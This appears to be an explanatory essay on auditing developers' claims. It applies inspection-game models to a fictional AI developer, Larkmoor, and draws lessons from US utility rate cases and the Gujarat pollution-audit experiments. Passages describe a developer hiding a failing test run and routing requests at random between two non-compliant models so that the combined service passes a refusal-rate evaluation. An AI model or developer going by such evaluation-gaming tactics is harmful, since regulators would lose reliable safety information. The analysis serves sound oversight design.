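Suppose Larkmoor's annual turnover is $40 billion. A fine of 3% of turnover, the AI Act's ceiling for developers of general-purpose models, is $1.2 billion. If G is $100 million and d is 0.8, the regulator must audit with a probability of at least 100 / (0.8 × 1,200), or 10.4%. The formula assumes that Larkmoor keeps the $100 million even when the audit exposes it. If the regulator could also recover that money, 9.6% would be enough.

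A regulator may be able to deter false claims by auditing only about one in ten claims, but this depends heavily on the other numbers.

| Gain from the false claim | Fine | Chance that an audit detects it | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.2 billion | 80% | 10.4% |
| $100 million | $1.2 billion | 40% | 20.8% |
| $100 million | $1.2 billion | 8% | Over 100%, so impossible |
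| $1 billion | $1.2 billion | 80% | Over 100%, so impossible |
| $100 million | $1 million | 80% | Over 100%, so impossible |

Deterrence depends on the fine Larkmoor expects to pay, not the legal maximum. If it expects the regulator to impose only a tenth of the maximum, or $120 million, even an audit of every claim would not quite deter it.

The last row uses a cap of $1 million, the same as California's maximum penalty per violation. Even if the regulator audited every claim and every audit succeeded, the expected fine would be a hundredth of the $100 million gain. With d at 0.8 and an audit certain, the one false claim would have to involve 125 separate violations for the expected fine to equal the gain. A fine of this size can deter only lies worth less than $1 million. Larger ones must be deterred by other consequences, such as lawsuits, lost customers or an order to withdraw the model.

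If audits also wrongly contradict 5% of true claims, Larkmoor risks a fine even when it tells the truth, which makes honesty less attractive. Deterrence then depends on the gap between the 80% detection rate and the 5% false-positive rate, and the regulator has to audit with a probability of 11.1%. An honest developer would pay an average of about $6.7 million per claim in undeserved fines, so developers would reasonably want a right of appeal before accepting such a scheme.

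### Making developers pay first

A developer pays a fine only after something has gone wrong. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a scheme in which each developer instead pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, whose value depends on how the developer's system performs in the regulator's tests. The regulator designs the licences so that developers can expect to earn back the fee only if their systems comply with the rules. Developers whose systems don't comply then stay out of the market without anyone having to prove a violation. The regulator needs only to observe each system's outputs, and the design accounts for chance results in a limited number of tests.

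Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant. (The set of non-compliant systems must also include its own boundary, a technical condition.) Otherwise a developer can cheat by mixing non-compliant systems. Suppose a rule requires models to refuse at least 70% of dangerous requests in each of two areas, biology and hacking. Larkmoor has one model that refuses 95% of the biology requests and 55% of the hacking requests, and another that does the reverse, so both fail. If Larkmoor sends each request to one of the two at random, the service refuses 75% of each kind and passes, although neither model has improved.

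The regulator could tighten the rule until no such mixture passed, but it would then also reject an honest developer whose single model refuses 75% of both kinds, because the two services look the same from outside. Checklist rules, where failing any item means failing overall, are especially prone to this problem. An inspector who could examine Larkmoor's systems would see straight away that there were two models, which is an argument for audit powers that go beyond external testing.

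The scheme has not been tried on claims like Larkmoor's. The experiments dealt with fairness and with classifiers that rely on misleading features of their data. The basic model also assumes that developers know how well their systems will perform, but they often don't know this for dangerous capabilities.

### The regulator's temptation to stop

An audit rate of 10.4% deters false claims only if developers believe the regulator will keep auditing at that rate. Suppose they do, and all of them tell the truth. The regulator then spends, say, $5 million on each audit and never finds a false claim. Its staff could be doing other work, and the finance ministry will question the spending. But if the regulator stops auditing, lying becomes profitable again. The regulator lacks commitment, the ability to bind itself in advance to audit at a stated rate even when each audit looks unlikely to find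 anything.

Game theorists study this situation with inspection games, which they have applied to arms control, tax evasion and fare evasion. Suppose the regulator values catching a false claim at $100 million, decides about each audit on its merits, and gets nothing from the fines. If a share q of claims is false and an audit catches a false claim 80% of the time, the average benefit of an audit is q × 0.8 × $100 million. This equals the $5 million cost of an audit when q is 6.25%, or one claim in sixteen.

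The share of false claims stays at 6.25% because at any other rate somebody would change their behaviour. If more claims were false, every audit would be worth its cost, so the regulator would audit everything and developers would stop lying. If fewer were false, no audit would be worth its cost, so the regulator would stop auditing and all developers would lie. The same reasoning keeps the audit rate at 10.4%, where developers do equally well on average whether they lie or tell the truth.

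Suppose the regulator receives 400 claims like Larkmoor's over several years, of which about 25 are false. It audits about 42 claims, at a cost of roughly $210 million, and catches about two of the false ones. If it could commit to auditing at a rate just above 10.4%, it would do practically the same number of audits for the same money, and there would be no false claims. It would then catch nobody, so anyone who judged it by the number of false claims it caught would think it was wasting its budget.

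Raising the fine doesn't help a regulator that can't commit to an audit rate in advance. If the fine doubles to $2.4 billion, the audit rate that keeps developers indifferent between true and false claims falls to 5.2%, so the regulator does half as many audits. The share of false claims stays at 6.25%, because it depends only on the cost of an audit, the chance of detection and the value of catching a false claim. Cutting the cost of an audit to $1 million would lower the share to 1.25%.

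Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studied the same problem in a richer model, where the party that audits also decides how much the firm produces. Some dishonesty remains there too. The firm earns no information rent, whether its costs are high or low. A high-cost firm has to produce more than it would if everyone knew its costs, whereas in Baron and Myerson's model it produces less. A likely reason for the higher output is that a bigger project makes an audit more worthwhile, and so makes the threat of one more believable. Khalil also finds that audits are more frequent without commitment than with it, whereas in the simple game the rates are almost the same, so a lack of commitment may lead to more audits as well as more lies.

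These results depend on what the regulator wants. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models audits of companies that must remove a person's data from a trained AI model on request. The auditor in this model counts fines as income, so higher fines make audits more attractive and companies comply better, although the effect levels off as fines rise. In the simple game, a regulator that valued the $1.2 billion fine on top of the $100 million would audit until false claims fell to about 0.5%. However, an agency that profits from finding violations may report some that didn't happen.

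Auditing Larkmoor's model also teaches the regulator how frontier models work and how to test the next one. If that knowledge were worth $3 million, the audit would in effect cost only $2 million, and false claims would settle at 2.5%. No real regulator will calculate like this, and the percentages are only illustrative. But a regulator with a limited budget and no obligation to audit will probably drift towards auditing too little when everything looks fine.

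The commitment problem arises mostly when a claim looks fine. Suppose a Larkmoor employee tells the regulator about the missing test run that scored 58, and the regulator now thinks there is a 30% chance that the letter is false. An audit is then worth $24 million on average and costs $5 million, so the regulator will want to do it even without a legal duty. A discretionary power works well in such cases.

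### How a duty to audit helps

A statutory duty to audit is the simplest form of commitment. If the law requires the regulator to audit a certain share of claims, developers don't have to guess whether it will do so, and officials can't cancel the programme for finding nothing. A discretionary power usually leaves the rate open, which makes audits easy to stop. In the example, a law could require audits of 11% of claims, chosen by lottery, so developers would know the rate but not whose claims would be audited next.

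However, a law can fix the number of audits more easily than their quality. Suppose the regulator must audit every claim but has little money and does each audit badly, so that d is only 5%. The expected fine for a false claim is then $60 million, less than the $100 million gain, so developers will lie. Thorough audits of 11% of the claims would have deterred them. If years of audits find nothing, the legislature may also be tempted to repeal the duty or cut its funding, although repealing a law is slower and more public than quietly doing fewer audits.

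A regulator could instead publicly commit to an inspection strategy before companies act, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call inspector leadership. In the model by Lin and colleagues, the auditor always does better overall by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret, but companies may then comply less. If the auditor cares enough about income from fines, net of costs, it will announce fewer inspections than it would have carried out in secret. So commitment reduces violations only if the regulator, or whoever writes its mandate, cares enough about reducing them. The size of these effects may be very different for frontier AI, since Lin and colleagues calibrated their simulations on a 7,850-parameter classifier of handwritten digits.

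*Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as if it could fully commit to an audit policy in advance, provided it hands the policy to a manager with a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals. It would do worse if it kept control and tied itself directly to the same totals. For AI, this might mean an audit office whose head answers for the number and thoroughness of its audits, not for how many developers it catches lying.

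Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, proposes a more unusual remedy, in which the firm reports to a mediator instead of the auditing party. The mediator picks a contract partly at random, and the auditing party sees the contract but not the report, so it never knows exactly what the firm said. The scheme can therefore control how much the auditing party learns, which affects whether it wants to audit. This is clever, but a regulator that had deliberately avoided reading a developer's safety report would struggle to explain itself after an accident. A statutory duty is much easier to understand and enforce.

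### Auditors who side with the firm

So far the auditor has reported whatever it found. But Larkmoor stands to gain $100 million from a false claim, and it could pay the auditor some of that to keep quiet.

In Armstrong and Sappington's model, a regulator sometimes obtains proof that a firm's costs are low, and the firm would like it to hide the proof. The government can keep the regulator honest by rewarding it for the proof with at least as much as the firm could offer as a bribe. If bribery were easy, the water company could offer up to the $80 million it has at stake. In practice it would have to use indirect favours, such as a well-paid job later. If the company must spend $2 to give the regulator something worth $1, the reward must be at least $40 million.

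No government pays its officials rewards like that. In the model, the government can also give the firm less to gain from a corrupt regulator. If it raises the high-cost price to $7, the firm has only $60 million at stake, and a reward of $30 million is enough. An AI regulator could get a similar effect by letting developers release models in stages, with a new check at each stage, so no single favourable audit would be worth $100 million. In Armstrong and Sappington's model, the possibility of corruption leaves the firm worse off once the government responds to it. Even a developer that doesn't intend to bribe anyone therefore has some interest in auditors whose independence nobody doubts.

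Managers may bribe private auditors through ordinary contracts. In *Optimal Regulation of Auditing* (Immordino and Pagano, 2005), managers offer their auditors profitable consulting work on condition that the audit report is favourable. Enforcing any given auditing standard then takes more resources, so the regulator has to settle for a lower one. Even without collusion, the best standard the regulator can set is below the ideal because enforcement costs money.

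Immordino and Pagano cite the 2003 collapse of the Italian food company Parmalat to show why standards of evidence matter. An auditing firm had accepted a copy of a fax, supposedly from Bank of America, as proof that a subsidiary had a €3.6 billion credit and €336 million in cash. The fax was fake, and the auditors would have learned this by asking the bank. An AI auditor who accepts a developer's summary of its test logs makes the same kind of mistake.

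A ban on consulting by auditors would remove this form of bribe, but Immordino and Pagano find that it isn't always the best policy, because an auditor who already knows a company can often advise it more cheaply. They would allow auditors to consult as long as the profits from combining the two roles stay below a level that depends on how efficiently the regulator can enforce its standards. This matters for AI because few organisations can test frontier models, and developers may want to hire those same organisations for advice.

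Collusion and a lack of commitment make each other worse. In the inspection game, suppose half of the auditors who discover a false claim agree to bury it. The effective detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, so the regulator has to audit twice as often to deter lying. If it can't commit to an audit rate, the share of false claims doubles to 12.5%. If the effective detection rate falls below 5%, even auditing a claim that is certainly false isn't worth the $5 million cost, so the regulator stops auditing. A larger fine doesn't change this, because the regulator gets nothing from the fine.

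*Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) reaches a similar conclusion using a full model of collusion. An auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even when the penalties for fraud are very stiff. The paper concludes that independent external auditors are needed, which supports the worry of Stein and colleagues about auditors selected by the developer.

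Using more than one auditor may help. Armstrong and Sappington cite research in which several regulators each observe a different aspect of a firm's performance, which makes collusion easier to prevent. They also cite earlier work in which an honest regulator can notice that another is corrupt and report it. If one team tested Larkmoor's model and another read its internal records, Larkmoor would have to win over both. Even if it persuaded the testers to stay silent about a score of 58, the second team might find the score in the logs.

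## How utility regulators check the costs that companies report

In the United States, state commissions set the prices that privately owned electricity and gas companies may charge. As in Baron and Besanko's model, the commissions get most of their cost figures from the companies. They check these figures in a proceeding that resembles a trial, where other parties can question the company and dispute its evidence. AI regulators have nothing quite like this process, which has worked fairly well for some kinds of cost and badly for others.

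### From filing to decision

In a rate case, a utility commission examines a company's reported costs and sets its prices. Either the company or the commission can start one. Suppose a fictional company, Calder Electric, applies to raise its prices. It files written testimony from its managers and hired experts, along with accounts for a test year, a 12-month period that represents all the years the new prices will cover.

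The commission's staff then examine the filing, and in many states so does a consumer advocate, a public office that represents customers. Large industrial users and environmental groups can also join the case. All of these parties can send Calder data requests, which are written demands for documents and explanations. Suppose the advocate asks for the contracts behind a $90 million bill for trimming trees near power lines, and learns that a sister company of Calder did the work. The advocate's expert testifies that an outside contractor would have charged $70 million. Calder's witnesses respond, and at public hearings the lawyers cross-examine each other's witnesses.

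Some cases end in a settlement. In the others the commissioners vote, sometimes more than a year after the filing. They must state their findings of fact and base them on the evidence in the record. *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs* (Fremeth and Holburn, 2010) explains that courts often defer to commissions on matters of substance but are more willing to overturn their decisions for faulty procedure. So the commission needs the contracts and the expert's testimony to refuse Calder the extra $20 million, and can't do so just because its members are suspicious.

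Utility regulation treats whatever an interested party submits as "inherently suspect", as Wirick, Lawton and colleagues put it in *Information Risk in Emerging Utility Markets* (1996). They consider this one of the system's great strengths and one of its greatest drawbacks.

### What customers pay for

The commission works out how much revenue the company needs each year:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)

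The rate base is the value of the capital the company owns, such as power lines, substations and repair trucks. Depreciation spreads the cost of that capital over its lifetime, and the allowed return pays the lenders and shareholders who financed it. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) gives the example of a company with a rate base of $10 billion and a return of 8%, which can collect a return of $800 million a year. Suppose Calder has the same rate base and return, plus $1.5 billion of operating costs, $400 million of depreciation and $300 million of taxes. It then needs $3 billion a year, so if it sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

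Fuel and wages are fairly easy to check, but the return to investors is much harder. Suppose Calder gets half its money from lenders, who earn 5%, and half from shareholders, who earn 11%, for an average return of 8%. The commission can see the interest rate on Calder's loans, but nobody can observe the lowest return that shareholders would accept. Each percentage point on the shareholders' return costs customers $50 million a year, two and a half times the amount at stake in the argument about trees.

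Two tests limit what goes into the rate base. Under the "used and useful" test, customers pay a return only on assets that serve them. Federal court decisions established this standard but did not say how commissions should apply it. In a prudence review, a commission judges after the fact whether a utility's spending was reasonable and may be recovered from customers.

An asset can pass one test and fail the other. If Calder builds a $500 million power station on a sensible forecast and demand then falls, the spending was prudent, but the idle station is not useful. If the station runs every day but cost twice what it should have because Calder never asked for competing bids, it is useful, but half the spending was imprudent. Removing the whole station from the rate base would save customers $40 million a year in returns, plus depreciation.

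### Judging with hindsight

A prudence review usually asks what a reasonable manager would have done with the information available at the time. Some commissions have been stricter. Louisiana's, for example, refused to let Gulf States Utilities include $1.4 billion in its rate base, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Fremeth and Holburn report that the court allowed a commission to measure imprudence by how far the company fell short of the best result "in retrospect", even if its judgment had been reasonable. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1991.

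The main objection to judging costs in hindsight is that it deters investment. Suppose investors would finance a one-year project for Calder at 8%, but think there is a 10% chance that the commission will later disallow the entire cost. For every $100 they put in, they can expect to get back 90% of $108, or $97.20. They would need a 20% return to make the project worthwhile. The commission won't allow that, so Calder doesn't build, even if the project is good.

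The argument is strong where a commission wants the company to build, as most now do with power grids. The case for hindsight is that results are easier to observe than the quality of a decision. Calder's managers write the memos that record their reasons, so a reasonable-judgment test partly rewards good paperwork. A commission that judges the result doesn't have to reconstruct what the managers knew, but it will punish some companies that were merely unlucky. The reasonable-judgment test seems fairer where the company had to keep honest records at the time.

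### The advantage of filing first

The party that wants to change prices has to prove its case. This helps customers when costs are rising, because a company that wants more money must justify it. Fremeth and Holburn (2009), in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Rate-Making*, describe how Commonwealth Edison, the largest electric utility in Illinois, requested an increase of $345 million a year in August 2005. It had spent more than $2 billion on its network after a run of power failures. The filing contained over 600 pages of evidence on more than 100 cost issues. After almost a year of hearings, the commission allowed a smaller increase than the company had requested.

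When a utility's costs fall, it has no reason to file anything, and the commission has to build the case for a price cut on a fixed budget. Duke Energy, which supplies the Carolinas, under-reported its regulated income by $124 million between 1998 and 2000, partly by charging the expenses of an unregulated business to its regulated accounts. The regulators did not notice for almost three years, until an analyst in Duke's accounting department told them.

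Duke settled and had to adopt more transparent accounting. This soon helped the staff of South Carolina's commission, who saw from a quarterly report in 2003 that Duke was earning 14.25% on its shareholders' money when its target was 12.25%. Duke agreed to cut its prices by $30 million a year, partly to avoid a full investigation. Fremeth and Holburn acknowledge that these two cases may not be typical.

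Even in a case about rising costs, the company submits its evidence first. It chooses which studies to commission and how to present them, and its opponents have to find the weak points before the deadlines pass.

### Experience, staff and opponents

Fremeth and Holburn's larger study, from 2010, tested whether better-informed commissions decide differently. It covered 190 privately owned electric companies in 48 states from 1980 to 2000, with one observation per company per year. Commissions raised prices 947 times and cut them 218 times. In a typical year a company had about a 24% chance of an increase and a 5% chance of a cut.

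Fremeth and Holburn could not measure what each commission knew, so they used proxies, chiefly the commissioners' average time in office and the number of commission staff per resident. They then estimated how each proxy affected the chance of an increase or a cut, controlling for changes in interest rates, fuel costs and investment, and for fixed differences between states and between companies.

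| Change | Chance of an increase in a given year | Chance of a cut in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners' average time in office rises from 3.9 to 6.7 years | Down 2.3 points | Up 1.9 points |
| Commission staff rise from 39 to 83 per million residents | No clear effect | Up 1.2 points |
| The state has a consumer advocate | Down 10.2 points | No clear effect |
| Industrial and commercial customers' share of sales rises from 64% to 72% | Down 9.2 points | Up 5.9 points |

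Experience has a large effect on cuts, given how rare they are. Staff numbers have a small effect, given that the change in the table more than doubles the workforce. The consumer advocate has the biggest effect on increases but no detectable effect on cuts. Fremeth and Holburn expected this because advocates see a company's records when it files for an increase but have little access to them at other times.

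These findings call for caution because time in office is a crude measure of knowledge and the data do not show which side started each case. Long-serving commissioners might also favour customers for some other reason, such as close ties to large industrial users. Fremeth and Holburn checked for this and found that experience raised the chance of a cut less where industrial customers were strong, the opposite of what would be expected if such ties explained the result. They also used one-sided statistical tests because they had predicted the direction of each effect. Under the more common two-sided test, the effect of staff on cuts and the effect of experience on increases would both narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

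The study also counted price changes without judging whether they were right, so an experienced commission that cut prices too far would look like a well-informed one.

### Returns that rise faster than they fall

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis studied the return for shareholders, which is the hardest number in a rate case to check. They compared the returns that commissions allowed in all significant US electricity and gas rate cases from 1980 to 2022 with several benchmarks for what shareholders would have needed. They estimate that over the past three decades the allowed returns exceeded the benchmarks by one to five percentage points, which cost customers about $7 billion a year, or between $3 billion and $11 billion depending on the benchmark.

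Timing is part of the explanation. Allowed returns rose fairly quickly when market interest rates rose, but came down slowly when rates fell. Companies also waited longer to file again when their existing return was generous. An extra year between cases was associated with a premium 0.14 points higher, which for Calder would be worth about $7 million a year. Commissions also made some simple mistakes, often rounding returns to whole numbers even though a fraction of a point can cost customers millions.

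Fully litigated cases produced returns about 0.3 points lower than cases that settled. This is only a correlation, and commissions that were already tougher may have litigated more cases. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found weaker evidence on commissioners' experience than Fremeth and Holburn did. Commissions with longer-serving members allowed slightly lower returns, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies and between states.

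The size of the premium is open to dispute because nobody can observe the return shareholders need. The estimate that assumes the highest cost of equity gives a premium of only 0.5 to 2 points. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Utilities could argue that the premium pays investors for the risk of disallowances like the one in Louisiana. But Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the companies' credit ratings had barely changed over 35 years, which suggests that the industry has not become much riskier.

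They propose that commissions hold rate cases on a fixed schedule, so that companies can't choose the timing. They also suggest that the commission publish its own estimate of the shareholders' return before the company responds, so that the argument starts from the regulator's number. Both changes would cost little, but a commission with little financial expertise might bias the debate with a bad estimate.

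### California's power to look at any time

Section 314 of California's Public Utilities Code lets the state's utility commission, one of the largest in the country, inspect a utility's accounts, books and papers "at any time" and question any officer or employee under oath. The commission does not need a rate case or any suspicion of wrongdoing to do so, which makes its audit power almost entirely discretionary.

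Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission, however, spend most of their time reacting to what companies file. CLEE's *Exploring the Possibility of a New California Public Utilities Commission Investigative Unit* (2026), a working draft from an energy law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that each large utility has a general rate case every four years, which can generate tens of thousands of pages. The commission's rules set an 18-month timetable, but from 2017 to 2024 the first phase, which settles the company's total revenue, took over 26 months on average. Utilities also file between 600 and 1,300 advice letters a year, or roughly two to five every working day, mostly to ask for changes to prices or services. They also keep more than 300 balancing accounts, which track the difference between approved and actual costs.

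According to CLEE, the commission and the other parties look closely at only a fraction of this material. Costs approved in an earlier rate case get especially little attention.

California law also requires the commission to audit utilities on a schedule, which legislators have loosened over the years. An older version of the California Public Utilities Code required the commission to "inspect and audit" the books of every utility with more than 1,000 customers at least once every three years. By 2019 the three-year rule applied only to companies with more than 10,000 customers, and the commission could follow the rate case cycle instead. A later version of section 314.5 of the code requires "a review or audit" of each electric and gas company every five years, and requires the commission to choose its audits according to risk. The last change may well be an improvement, since giving every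 company equal attention wastes effort on the safe ones, but a review can be much shallower than an audit.

The California State Auditor (2014), an independent state office, found that for more than thirty years the commission had failed to send its audit results to the state's tax board as the law required. The tax board thought the requirement was out of date, but neither body asked the legislature to repeal it. The lapse probably did little harm, but it shows that a regulator can neglect a statutory duty if nobody checks, which weakens the argument that such a duty solves the commitment problem.

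The same audit found more serious gaps. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the commission had reviewed only 58% of the value of the three largest utilities' balancing accounts, and had never looked at other accounts worth $37.6 billion between 2009 and 2011. The Auditor did not say whether customers had paid too much, but recommended that the law require a risk-based review of all these accounts (California State Auditor, *Report 2013-109 All Recommendation Responses*). Nine years later, the California State Auditor (2023) concluded that the state's consumer advocate was reviewing too few of them and had no risk-based way of choosing which to review.

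The Auditor's 2022 report on wildfires was harsher. It found that the commission did not audit all utility territories consistently and missed several areas with a high fire risk, according to EWG (2022), an environmental advocacy group that quotes the report. When the commission's audits did find violations, it did not use its power to impose penalties.

In response to the 2023 audit, the commission said that utilities must now calculate their actual rate of return every year, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2022-115 All Recommendation Responses*. This is a cheap way to make a company disclose excess earnings, and it resembles the routine report that exposed Duke's in 2003.

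CLEE proposes a special investigative unit inside the commission, with experienced analysts to examine utilities' spending outside the rate case and its deadlines. The unit would publish its findings but have no power to change prices, so a utility could answer any criticism in its next rate case. The existing audits branch wouldn't do this work, because it checks that transactions are accurate and well documented and doesn't normally assess whether the spending was wise.

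The proposal needs no new legal powers, which is an advantage but also a reason for doubt. The commission could have done all this already, but rate cases took up its staff's time. A unit with its own budget and a published programme might keep working through a big rate case, but one that relied on borrowed analysts would probably lose them.

### Which information needs an audit

No commission can check everything. Wirick and colleagues, who worked at a research institute that served the state commissions, offer a way to set priorities. They say the main purpose of an audit is to reduce information risk, the risk that a commission makes a wrong decision because it relied on faulty information. That risk depends on four factors.

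- The size of the decision that depends on the information. The name of a utility's chief executive hardly matters, while the value of its rate base affects every bill.
- How easily anyone can verify it. A company may report an official price index that drives its prices, but the commission can look the index up. The prices a company pays its own affiliates come from internal calculations that outsiders rarely see.
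- Its materiality, meaning whether an error would change a reasonable person's decision. Small sums can be material if they involve fraud or a broken rule.
- The relationship between the commission and the source. Risk rises when the company has less reason to cooperate or has begun to label more of its data confidential.

A commission can sometimes deal with a high information risk without an audit. The cheapest remedies are to require a report, prescribe a standard format and check the figures for consistency from a desk. The next steps are an audit by an independent firm, an audit by the commission's staff or contractors, and finally collecting information without using the company. Wirick and colleagues advise commissions to spend more on checking until the next step would cost more than it is worth. They admit that information risk is difficult to measure, so the factors are best treated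 as a checklist.

They also distinguish verification audits, which check what a company has submitted, from discovery audits, which look for things it has not reported. Calder's tree-trimming contracts could have come up in a verification audit, because the $90 million was in the filing. If Calder had neglected its repairs, its accounts might have shown only low costs, and the commission would have needed a discovery audit to find the neglect. Larkmoor's undisclosed use of a stronger model inside the company is a similar problem.

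### What AI regulators could borrow

The rule about burden of proof applies most directly to AI. California and the EU let developers release a general-purpose model without a regulator's approval, so a regulator that doubts Larkmoor's letter has to assemble the evidence itself, as a commission does when it wants a price cut. If Larkmoor had to justify its claim before release, it would have to hand over the material that others need to challenge the claim. The regulator would still need capable staff, because a poorly informed regulator tends to accept what it can't rebut.

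Regulators could also use discovery to check AI developers' claims. A data request for every run of the biology test, including any that the report left out, would have revealed the score of 58 unless Larkmoor lied in a formal answer. Utilities, like AI developers, worry about trade secrets, so commissions issue protective orders that restrict who may see the documents and what they may do with them.

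AI regulation has no equivalent of the consumer advocate. A public office with access to Larkmoor's records could be assigned to argue that the model is more dangerous than the company claims. The office would sometimes exaggerate, as the parties in a rate case do, but the regulator would hear both sides. The result for consumer advocates is among the largest in Fremeth and Holburn's study, so an advocate may be the most valuable feature of utility regulation to copy. The office would need security clearances and technical staff, which would make it much more expensive than a utility advocate.

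Commissions also benefit from long-serving staff. When South Carolina's commission found Duke's excess earnings, its executive director had worked there for 30 years. Knowledge of a particular AI model goes out of date much faster than knowledge of a power network, but an official who has read five of Larkmoor's reports will know which details it tends to leave out.

Other features of rate regulation have no counterpart in AI regulation. A commission sets a price, so it can compromise when it is only partly convinced by a claim, and a later case can correct many of its mistakes. It also controls the utility's revenue, which gives the utility a continuing reason to cooperate. A decision about releasing a model leaves less room for compromise, even if the release is staged, and a developer doesn't depend on the regulator for its income.

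Utilities also keep their books in standard formats that accountants have refined over decades, whereas AI developers have no agreed way to record a test. Even with good books, commissions struggle with the return for shareholders, which is an estimate that each side can push in its own favour. Larkmoor's claim about its model is much more like that estimate than like a fuel bill. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest that the regulator publish its own figure first, which would be useful here because Larkmoor set its own danger threshold.

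The biggest difference is speed. A proceeding as long as a California rate case would end after the model under review had become obsolete. Larkmoor's testing procedures, record-keeping and security change more slowly than its models, so a regulator could examine them in depth every year or two and use shorter checks for each new model.

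## What discretionary and mandatory checks have achieved in other industries

It is unclear from the utility commissions' record whether inspectors achieve more by choosing their own targets or by following a rule, because no commission has tried both on comparable companies. An environmental regulator in India made that comparison between 2009 and 2011.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat limits what factories may release into the air and water. Its Pollution Control Board can order a plant to close, and it can cut off the plant's electricity and water. The board has too few qualified inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules prescribe, so its staff decide which ones to visit.

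In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report an experiment they ran with the board on 960 highly polluting plants. They picked 480 at random for extra inspections, and the other 480 stayed under the old system. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in field experiments, each plant picked was sure of one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, which comes to about three a year, the prescribed minimum. The board could not choose which of these 480 plants got the extra visits.

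The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections but achieved little. In their *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), Duflo and colleagues report that 61.4% of pollution readings met the legal limit at plants outside the treatment group. Extra inspections raised this by 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the true effect could be close to zero. The extra inspections had no detectable effect on the share of readings above two, five or ten times the limit. A letter the board sent to some plants, reminding them of their obligations, had no significant effect either.

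One reason may be that inspections seldom led the board to act. It took no action in 83% of the decisions that Duflo and colleagues studied. Even when a plant's latest reading was more than five times the limit, the board took no action about 70% of the time, although some of those plants may already have installed new equipment. When the board did act, the process could take months. It inspected one plant in September 2008, ordered it to close in January, found its new equipment inadequate, ordered it to close again in May, and let it restart in June after it had changed its production process.

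### What the inspectors' judgment was worth

The experiment both added inspections and took away the board's choice of where to send them. No group of plants got extra inspections that the board had chosen, so to separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues modeled how plants and the board behave.

In the model, a plant already has pollution-control equipment and decides whether to pay to run it. It does so when

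c < I × V

Here c is the yearly cost of running the equipment, I is the number of inspections the plant expects in a year, and V is the penalty the plant would avoid at each inspection by polluting less.

Suppose a regulator can make 150 inspections a year at 100 identical plants. Running pollution-control equipment costs each plant $3,000 a year and saves it $1,000 in expected penalties per inspection (V). If the regulator spreads its inspections evenly, each plant expects 1.5 visits and would save only $1,500, so none runs its equipment. If the regulator instead visits 37 plants four times each, and their operators know this in advance, all 37 run it because each saves $4,000. Real plants differ, so a regulator that inspects only the dirtiest will miss others that could clean up cheaply.

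Duflo and colleagues estimate that when the board chose which plants to inspect, half could expect less than one inspection a year, while those that looked dirtiest might get ten. In their simulations, the inspections the board chose led to three times more pollution abatement than the same number assigned at random.

The board did this with very poor information. The estimates in the supplement imply that it could observe less than 2% of the variation in pollution that the plants' basic characteristics did not explain. After the experiment, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and did not share the results with the board. Over the following year, when the average was 1.39 inspections, plants with readings at least five times the limit still received 0.67 more inspections than plants that complied. This link remained after the researchers allowed for the board's own recent readings,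 so inspectors were probably using other signs, perhaps neighbours' complaints or visible smoke.

The threefold advantage is an estimate that depends on a model, which assumes that the board chose its targets to reduce pollution. A corrupt inspector might instead choose those most likely to pay bribes. Even so, the result is evidence against replacing officials' judgment with random selection.

The Gujarat result is consistent with the earlier case for a lottery, which assumed a fine twelve times the value of a false claim, so that a small chance of a single audit was enough to deter one. In Gujarat the penalties were weak, and a plant had to expect several visits before it cleaned up. A regulator can spread visits evenly if one failed audit is ruinous, but has to concentrate them on likely offenders if its penalties are weaker.

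### Who pays the auditor

About half of the plants in the study also faced a mandatory audit. The law required them to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the board, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Fighting Pollution with Data* (Pande and Datla, 2016), a Harvard teaching case, describes how by 2010 the board was overwhelmed and its audit system was problematic.

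The same four economists tested a reform in *Truth-telling by Third Party Auditors and The Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the board picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

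Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the limit when true emissions were higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The reduction was modest compared with the differences between plants, but it came from changing the auditors' incentives without changing the pollution limits or the penalties.

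The supplement to the inspection study allows a rough comparison of the two reforms, using measurements taken at the end of the experiment.

| Threshold | Readings below it at plants with neither reform | Effect of extra random inspections | Effect of reformed audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 61.4% | +3.7 points | +2.9 points |
| Twice the limit | 81.3% | +1.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Five times the limit | 92.8% | +0.3 points | +1.2 points |
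| Ten times the limit | 97.5% | No change | +1.7 points |

Only the 3.7 and the 1.7 are statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. They suggest that random inspections moved some plants from just above the limit to just below it, while honest audits reduced the most extreme pollution. If so, counting compliant plants understates the benefit of the audits. Plants with both reforms were no more likely to comply than plants with reformed audits alone, but this estimate is also imprecise.

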